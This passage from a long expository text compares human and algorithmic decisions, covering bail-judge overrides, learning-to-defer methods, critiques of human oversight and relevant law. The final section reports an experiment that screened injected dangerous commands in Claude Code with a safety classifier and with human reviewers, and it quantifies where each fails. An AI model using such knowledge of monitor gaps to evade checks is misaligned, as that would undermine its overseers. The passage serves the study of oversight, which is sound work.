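People find it hard to stay below such a limit. Almost every case has something unusual, and few unusual details matter as much as a broken leg. Dawes adds that people remember striking exceptions ("I knew someone once...") better than the many cases in which the formula was right. Feedback can also mislead them. An admissions officer who sees an admitted student do well may credit their own judgment, although the teaching probably helped. The formula's mistakes are also easy to notice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better.

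### Bail judges and a points score

Most older studies compared experts and formulas working separately. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what happens when experts see a formula's recommendation and can override it. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants before trial while keeping *pretrial misconduct* (missed court dates and new arrests) low. They could consider a fact about a defendant only if it was relevant to that risk.

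The city's risk tool was a simple points score. Its designers picked facts that had predicted misconduct among local defendants, such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, and gave points for each. Scores in the top band, about 16 percent of cases, produced a recommendation to detain. The judges could override a recommendation for any reason, and they did so for 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

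Judges differ in how many people they release, in this court from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent. A strict judge might see little misconduct merely because she takes few chances. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 84 percent of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 84 percent who had the lowest scores. The judge's gap is

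ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool)

where each M is the misconduct rate among the people released. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, but draws the line somewhere else, has a gap of zero. A positive gap means that the judge's ranking is worse.

M(tool) is hard to measure because the lowest-scoring 84 percent include people whom judges detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. Depending on what one assumes they would have done, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

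The court's rota offered a way to estimate the missing outcomes. Within any one shift it was close to chance which judge heard which case, so the judges received similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They took all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants whom the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
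3. They fitted a straight line to the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The height of the line there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant in the group had gone free.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave a misconduct rate for the tool at every release rate the judges used.

The line showed a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for the defendants the tool recommended releasing. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16.2 percent of those released committed misconduct, the gap would be 2.4 percentage points.

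On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with following the tool at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and that 69 percent did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the first. Releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the misconduct rate, from 15.9 percent among the people the judges released to an estimated 14.7 percent.

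The method extends a line beyond most of the data, but in many low-score groups at least one judge had released every defendant, so the line did not need to be extended far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case or worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

### The judges who did better

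An estimated 10 percent of the judges beat the tool. The data were too noisy to identify them with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the tool from everyone else, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points on average, and the other group raised it by 3.5. Some of this difference reflects lasting skill, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

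The high-skill judges did not override less often than the others. The two groups had similar experience, politics and legal training. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Both groups also treated the facts in the points score in much the same way.

The high-skill and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues tested this much as Goldberg and Dawes had, by training a program to copy each group's release decisions from the facts in the score. The weaker judges did worse than their copies, as the clinicians and students in Dawes's table had. The high-skill judges did better than their copies, because what the copies left out as noise included real information about the defendants.

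The low-skill judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although both were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more lenient towards defendants with warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. They set cash bail more often, while the high-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

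The two groups also reacted differently after hearing the case of a person arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while out on bail. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate did not change. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, so the weaker judges seem to have seen reasons to overrule the model where there were none. They had little chance to discover the mistake, because no one could observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

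### What the bail study leaves open

All these comparisons use past cases, so they provide little evidence about new conditions. The bail data end in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the city's in-person interviews and the city suspended the tool. The study therefore doesn't show whether the points score or the judges would have done better in the months that followed. Dawes criticized people who said that experts would do better than formulas under some other conditions but offered no example. He called this an "argument from a vacuum", and it is a fair complaint against anyone who assumes that judges adapt better than formulas. But Meehl's broken-leg example shows that a formula can fail on facts missing from its data, so the assumption that the tool would have kept outperforming the judges is also unproven.

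Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges might care about something that the misconduct rate leaves out. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the tool would have, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for fairness does not explain why the others did poorly.

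A judge may still have released a riskier defendant to save that person's job or keep a family together. The law in this city did not allow such reasons, so by its standard the override was a mistake. They may be legitimate elsewhere, such as in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. A gap in one measured outcome would then be much weaker evidence about the quality of their decisions.

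Judges may also weigh the consequences for themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation changed the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who has followed official advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime. If so, some overrides reflect fear of blame rather than a different prediction, and that is a poor reason to allow more of them.

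When people value something the formula omits, they can often add it. Dawes gives the example of Denver, where police and civil liberties groups disagreed about a new type of bullet in the 1970s. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each point, and added up the ratings with equal weights. This process selected a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and injured less, and the city council adopted it. The approach works for values that people can state in advance, but not for considerations that nobody thinks of until the case arrives.

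In the bail study, judges chose for themselves when to depart from the tool, rather than having a model hand them its difficult cases, and they followed no written procedure. They generally decided from a short report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. Their 2.4-point gap may come from picking the wrong cases, deciding them badly, or both, and the study does not separate the two. People may do better when a trigger chooses the cases and a fixed procedure removes much of the discretion in deciding them. Even with free discretion, people are sometimes right to intervene, as child-protection staff have been when they corrected wrong scores.

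The study does give a rough idea of how much worse a simple rule performs than a learned model. Angelova and colleagues also trained a more advanced learned model on the facts in the points score. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, a sixth of the reduction the city would have gained by following the points score. For these defendants, replacing the learned model with a crude written rule would have raised misconduct far less than letting the judges overrule either one. However, the comparison covers ordinary bail cases, while a fallback receives cases that someone has reason to think are not ordinary.

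## The case for choosing between model and human case by case

Most of the bail judges overruled the points score in the wrong cases, or made bad decisions when they did. Machine-learning researchers have tried having a rule choose who decides instead. The rule sends each case to the model or the reviewer, whichever is likely to do less harm.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the oldest such rule in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs c, whatever the case. For a case x, the model gives each possible answer y a probability P(y | x), and p is the largest of these probabilities. If the model gives its most likely answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is

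(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Rejecting has a loss of c, so it has the lower expected loss when 1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower average loss.

If c is 0.1, one error counts as much as ten reviews, and the model answers only when it gives its top answer a probability of at least 90 percent. A higher c lowers that threshold, so fewer cases go to review. The blog post *Responsible Automation by Learning to Reject* gives a rule of thumb that c should be below (K − 1)/K when there are K equally common answers. The largest of K probabilities is always at least 1/K, so with two answers and a c above 0.5, the model would never send a case to review.

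The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.3, and let q be the probability that the patient is ill. Answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 20q, and answering "ill" has an expected loss of 1 − q. Review has a lower expected loss than either answer when q is between 0.015 and 0.7. A patient to whom the model gives a 95 percent probability of being healthy therefore goes to a reviewer, but one with a 75 percent probability of being ill does not.

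### A reviewer who also makes mistakes

Chow's c is the same for every case, but reviewers find some cases harder than others. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the cost of handing over into a fixed price for the reviewer's time, c₀, and the probability ε(x) that the reviewer gets case x wrong. The rule then hands a case over when

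1 − p(x) > c₀ + ε(x)

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the rule for any measure of harm. A case goes to the expert when the model's expected loss on it exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. This rule compares expected losses for each case, whereas the safety engineers' worked example compared the two error rates once, for all unfamiliar cases together.

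Handing a case to a person when the model is unsure can be worse than letting the model decide. Suppose the model is only 55 percent sure from a photograph that a patient needs more than routine recall, so it has a 45 percent chance of being wrong. With c at 0.1, Chow's rule sends the photograph to a person. Suppose also that the photograph is one of the 27 on which the seven Scottish ophthalmologists split four to three. At least three of the seven got it wrong, whatever the right answer is, so a reviewer picked at random from that group has at least a 43 percent chance of being wrong. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and the review adds 0.05, handing over has an expected loss of at least 0.48, compared with 0.45 for keeping the case.

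The opposite also happens. If the model is 90 percent sure of a photograph that reviewers misread only 2 percent of the time, handing over costs 0.07 and keeping it costs 0.10, so the confident case is the one to hand over. (The sums change if the reviewer can do something the model cannot, such as ordering another test.)

A reviewer who is worse than the model overall can still be useful. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared ways of finding acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. Physicians alone were right 80.8 percent of the time and the model alone 84.7 percent. When the model went first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, accuracy was 86.9 percent, and the model decided up to 79 percent of cases. When the physician went first and passed uncertain cases to the model,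 accuracy was 82.4 percent. The confidence intervals for 86.9 and 84.7 percent overlap considerably, so the gain over the model alone may be partly due to chance.

### Learning when to hand over

Nobody knows p(x) and ε(x) exactly, so a program has to estimate them. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model and the trigger together and counts the human's errors as well as the model's. A *chooser* is a trigger that someone has fitted to data in this way. Training looks for the model h and chooser r that minimise the average of

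(1 − r(x)) × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × (1[d(x) ≠ y] + c₀)

Here r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if it stays with the model, d(x) is the reviewer's decision, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model's errors count only on cases that stay with it, so it can be less accurate on cases that reviewers handle well and more accurate on the rest.

This quantity jumps between values instead of changing smoothly, so the usual training methods cannot minimise it directly. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a smooth substitute that treats "hand over" as an extra answer. For each example, training raises the score of the true answer, and also raises the score of "hand over" if the human got that example right. A new case goes to the reviewer if "hand over" has the highest score.

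Narasimhan and colleagues showed that this method trains badly when review has a fixed cost (c₀ above zero), because the substitute then also gives a little credit to every wrong answer. If a problem has 100 possible answers, c₀ is 0.1, and the reviewer always gets a particular case wrong, even a perfectly trained model would give the true answer a probability of only 0.10 and each wrong one about 0.009. With limited data, the model easily mistakes a wrong answer for the true one. In a test on pictures from 100 categories, the model's accuracy fell even on the training examples as c₀ rose.

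Their remedy is to estimate after training. One program estimates the probability of each answer, another estimates ε(x), and the rule above combines them. If the price of a reviewer's time goes up, the owner can change c₀ without retraining anything. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that this method loses at most c_max × A + 2B compared with the perfect rule, where A is the average error in the model's probabilities, added up over the possible answers, B is the average error in the estimate of ε, and c_max is the highest cost a single decision can have. A poor estimate of ε can therefore lead to a large loss even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

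A better measure of the model's uncertainty can also save reviewers work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added such a measure to learning to defer and tested it on X-rays for fluid around the lungs. This version handed over 36 percent of patients, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary method, with the same F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

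### What the chooser learns from

To estimate ε, the program needs past cases with a record of both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Such records are often incomplete. A program trained on bail records, for example, would have no direct evidence of how often judges detained people needlessly.

The problem is harder with a team of reviewers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that earlier methods for teams needed every member's decision on every training case. Banks and hospitals rarely have that data, because usually only one person reviews each case. Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system that needs only one decision per case. It trains a single program on the whole team's records, with the reviewer's identity as an input. The program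 can then learn what makes a case hard for everyone, and adjust for individual reviewers where there is enough data on them.

Earlier methods also ignored review capacity, so if one analyst was better than the model and all her colleagues, they would send her every case. Some researchers spread the work by adding a penalty for each reviewer, but a penalty fixed in training cannot account for a reviewer's day off. Alves and colleagues set each analyst's limit when the cases arrive, and a solver then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost for the whole batch.

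Assigning the whole batch at once can make a large difference. Imagine two fraud alerts and two analysts who each have time for one:

| | Analyst A is right | Analyst B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Alert 2 | 90% | 60% |

A rule that takes the alerts in order gives the first to A, who is slightly better at it, and leaves the second to B. On average, 1.55 of the two decisions are right, compared with 1.80 if A and B swap alerts.

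In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, the system matched or beat competing methods and lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 percent on average. The analysts were synthetic because no large public dataset contains several people's decisions on the same cases. Alves and colleagues made the simulated errors depend on the details of each alert, which is more realistic than random mistakes, but the tests cannot show whether real analysts err in patterns that a program can learn.

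Alves and colleagues also argue against training the model and chooser together. A model trained this way can learn to neglect the cases that are likely to go to reviewers, and it will then do worst on those cases if the reviewers are unavailable. They instead train the model on all cases so that it can stand in for the reviewers.

### CoDoC

The best-known medical test of this approach is *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), which used real clinicians' decisions and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It introduced CoDoC, a system that chooses between the model and a clinician for each case in breast-cancer and tuberculosis screening. Regulations or contracts may prevent a hospital from altering a diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only the model's confidence score.

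CoDoC learns from records that each contain the model's score, the clinicians' decision, and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. It estimates how well the model and the clinicians did at each score, and it hands cases to the clinicians when the score falls in the range where they did better. Only 243 of the 12,169 mammography cases used for fitting involved cancer, so raw counts at any one score would have been mostly noise. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores.

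Researchers tested CoDoC on 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In British practice, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
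| CoDoC with two readers, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Compared with ordinary double reading, CoDoC set to avoid false alarms would have spared about 200 women an unnecessary recall, found about three more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 percent. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25 percent drop in false positives, although the percentages in their results imply a drop of about 20 percent.

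The other setting is less clearly an improvement. It would have found about 14 more cancers but also caused roughly 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse than the readers' because their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points.

A repeat of the test paired CoDoC with another developer's model on 7,074 American breast exams. CoDoC and the radiologists both found 96.7 percent of cancers, and CoDoC cleared 90.9 percent of the women without cancer, compared with 84.5 percent for the radiologists. The set included only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have changed the detection rate by about three points.

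The tuberculosis results are less favourable and probably more informative. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays, using data on patients from Bangladesh. With three products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent without missing more disease. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant gain. Each combination of model and clinicians therefore has to be checked to see whether choosing case by case helps.

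Later work has applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0 percent.

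CoDoC's results are calculated from past decisions. The radiologists had read every woman's mammogram, and the calculation assumes that they would have read the ones CoDoC assigns to them equally well if they had received only those. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical".

### Reviewers who receive only the difficult cases

A reviewer's average accuracy is a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases a chooser sends them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard. The model gets 95 percent of the easy cases and 50 percent of the hard ones right, while the reviewer gets 97 percent and 75 percent right, or 92.6 percent overall. If the chooser sends the reviewer exactly the hard cases, the reviewer's accuracy drops to 75 percent because the cases are harder. Together, the model and the reviewer get 910 cases right. A manager who assumed the reviewer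 would still be 92.6 percent accurate would have expected 945.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build this into a method for deciding whether an organisation can rely on a software agent. They write the reliability of the whole system as

R = k × a + (1 − k) × a_h

where k is coverage, a is the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps, and a_h is the reviewers' success rate on the cases they receive. They warn that a_h may change whenever someone changes the trigger, because a more selective trigger may send harder cases. That is an argument and not a measurement, since no one reviewed the handed-over cases in their study. They assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of them right.

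They applied the method to 16 agents that answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to human review. They tested each agent at 31 reliability targets. A ten-point error in the assumed number could remove the benefit of automation in most combinations of agent and target. Under the 90 percent assumption, people had to review 53.0 percent of cases on average. Under an 80 percent assumption, they had to review 76.3 percent on average, and in 311 of the 496 combinations they had to review every case.

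The agents' accuracy was a poor guide to how much human review they needed. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach a reliability of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculate how accurate reviewers must be for each arrangement to meet its target. Reviewers would have to get at least 67.7 percent of the handed-over cases right with Sonnet 5, and at least 89.0 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna. An organisation can compare these figures with its own reviewers' accuracy, provided it measures that accuracy on handed-over cases.

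A chooser that estimates ε(x) for each case, as Alves and colleagues' does, can account for difficulty. But its estimates are based on records from the old mix of cases, so they don't reflect how reviewers' behavior will change once they see mostly hard cases or mostly healthy eyes.

### The chooser can fail too

In the Simplex architecture, engineers verify the decision module because everything else depends on it. Learning to defer puts a program fitted to data in that position. Its estimates of who will do better come from past cases, so they are least reliable on unfamiliar ones, where the engineers most want a fallback. (Whether any trigger can recognise such cases is a separate question.)

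In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) writes that existing methods for choosing between model and human perform worse when the data shift, mostly ignore changes over time, and assume a fixed set of experts. A new doctor has no record for the system to use, and an experienced one may have improved since the records were made. Montreuil also warns that an attacker could alter inputs to steer cases towards weaker decision-makers or overload the human experts. He has proved guarantees for a defence against such manipulation, but ordinary changes in staff and patients need other remedies.

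Soen and colleagues have made some progress on choosing between model and expert when the data shift. Their method compares the kinds of case the model handles well with those the expert handles well. It held up better than common alternatives when they corrupted the datasets in various ways.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, avoid training a chooser at all. They use *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers. Their method has four steps:

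1. Run the model on a calibration set, about 1,000 images with known labels, and record how poorly the model rated each true label.
2. Choose the cut-off that would have kept the true label on the list in, say, 95 percent of those images.
3. For a new image, list every label that passes the cut-off. If there is only one, accept it.
4. Otherwise, send the image to the expert with the best record of telling the listed labels apart.

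Suppose the cut-off admits any label with a probability of at least 0.2, and the model gives an image 0.55 for cat and 0.40 for dog, so both labels stay on the list. One expert is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent of the time on cats and dogs. Another is right 90 percent of the time overall but 97 percent of the time on cats and dogs, so the image goes to this second expert.

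On two sets of everyday images that many people had labelled, this method reached accuracies of 99.57 and 99.40 percent, beating both the model and the best expert, by up to 0.62 and 1.05 percentage points. It also spread the work over more people, so each expert it consulted had up to 11 times fewer images to label than under rules that favour the most accurate person. These figures are close to the best case, since Bary and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy and assumed detailed knowledge of every expert. The method got only gradually worse when they knew less about the experts.

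This method handles changes in reviewers fairly well. When someone joins the team, the owner adds a record of that person's past answers and doesn't have to retrain anything. The method handles changes in cases much less well, because the 95 percent guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. It also hands over every image with more than one plausible label without checking whether any expert would do better than the model. Chow's original rule has the same weakness.

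### When there is too little data to learn from

A fixed trigger may simply be the better choice when past cases are scarce. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, calculate roughly how many examples it takes to tell whether a learned chooser helps or harms:

n = 2α(1 − α) × ln(2/δ) / (q × β²)

In this formula, α is the probability that the confidence score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and β is how far α exceeds the level at which handing over breaks even. The share of cases handed over is q, and δ is the accepted chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. With α at 0.75, β at 0.1, q at 0.3 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 460 examples. Halving β quadruples that number.

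Jiang and colleagues tested this on language models that had to choose between answering, looking something up, passing the question to a stronger model, and declining. They compared always taking the same action, a coarse rule that picks one action for each of a few groups of questions, and a learned chooser that decides question by question. Lower losses are better:

| Test | Examples available | Examples needed | Same action always | Rule for groups | Learned chooser |
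|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (questions about misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about photographs) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.414 | 0.390 | 0.381 |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.755 |
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | does not apply | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |

The learned chooser did best on the two tests with plenty of data. On the logic problems, which had about a ninth of the examples needed, it did slightly worse than always taking the same action, and the rule for groups did best. On the text messages, the best single action was already right so often that no chooser could improve on it much.

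No people took part in these tests, and human reviewers may be less consistent than a stronger model, which would raise the number of examples needed. Even so, the results favour triggers that people can write down. A rule such as "Send every scan from the new camera to a grader" needs evidence only about that group of scans, not a precise score for each one.

The formula requires the most past cases when few cases go to the fallback. In the engineers' example, 2 percent of cases were unfamiliar. With q at 0.02 and the other values unchanged, telling whether a learned chooser was helping would take about 6,900 past cases, including about 140 unfamiliar ones with known outcomes. A kind of case that has never occurred has no records, so someone has to decide in advance whether it should go to the model or the fallback.

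## The case that human review gives false assurance

Handing a case to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer examines it properly. Critics of human review believe that reviewers often fail to do this, and that lawmakers and organisations rely on them anyway. Their criticism applies mainly to reviewers who approve or reject a model's answer.

### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should supervise the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

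Green first objects that human reviewers cannot do the work these policies give them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the software produces. Many of the laws let people request a human review after a decision, but they must know they have this right, and the decision may already have harmed them.

Green argues that discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because officials use it badly. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London, by contrast, trusted a live facial recognition system too much and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

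The policies that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it, but Green finds three conditions in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Most courts already meet the first condition, but this hasn't improved their decisions. Agencies try to meet the second by having the system explain its recommendations, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The third is hard to meet even with training.

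His second objection is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges, when sentencing, to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but thought judges' discretion was enough protection. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and that if it can change one, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

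Human review also changes who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a system into use. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust use of software acceptable, and that their success would make that use harder to oppose.

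### Why people accept wrong answers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without scrutiny. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A doctor who trusts a program might miss a disease that the program overlooked, or order an unnecessary test because the program recommended it.

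Green cites research showing that the bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. He also thinks the job itself is part of the problem. An agency usually buys a prediction program because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Green thinks it is harder to judge whether a prediction is good than to make one.

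People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to ignore a program after seeing it make mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe that most studies of automation bias concern tasks whose answer could be known at the time, such as diagnosing a patient or an aircraft fault, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions of what people will do. This difference may help explain why police officers accepted false matches while bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

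### Justification and public approval

Green does not want governments to remove the reviewers and let the software run alone. He proposes that an agency first publish a written case for using an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

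| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Algorithm decides alone or nearly alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the system, and tracking overrides after adoption. None of the policies he surveyed requires such tests before a system goes into use.

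The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which city departments publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and need the council's consent.

It is hard to argue against testing reviewers before relying on them. Through public approval, a council can decide whether a use of software is acceptable and who should answer for it, but its vote won't make reviewers more accurate. The grid also rates an algorithm as a whole, so it doesn't separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, as in the engineers' example of a model that does well on the first but may fail on the second.

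Most of his evidence is about people who see a recommendation before they decide. When the Scottish eye-screening software cannot read a photograph, it gives the grader no answer to defer to, so automation bias is less of a danger. But the objection about blame still applies, because a hospital could blame a grader for missing a disease even if it had given her too many photographs to examine.

### What the law requires

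The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators have said that this rule still applies when a human's involvement is only a "token gesture".

The EU's AI Act goes further. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them during use. This duty does not apply yet. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European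 Parliament's *AI Act* now has the rules starting on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

The AI Act mentions automation bias and requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a hospital that gives its staff too little time can cause the bias regardless of the provider's instructions. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

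The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now let software make most significant decisions alone, as long as they inform the people affected and allow them to contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

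### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code lets Anthropic's AI model Claude write software and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many customers to "auto mode", in which a separate program called a classifier approves each action or blocks it as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two methods.

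A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier.

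The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

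The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and caught commands at the same rate, the number of blocked commands would have risen from 937 to 943. An increase of six gives little support for the idea that people notice what software misses.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This makes it easy to overestimate how much protection review gives. Suppose a software agent proposes 100 dangerous commands in a year, and a manager expects reviewers to stop 90. At the testers' average rate, 86 would run instead of 10, and at their late-session rate, 95 would run.

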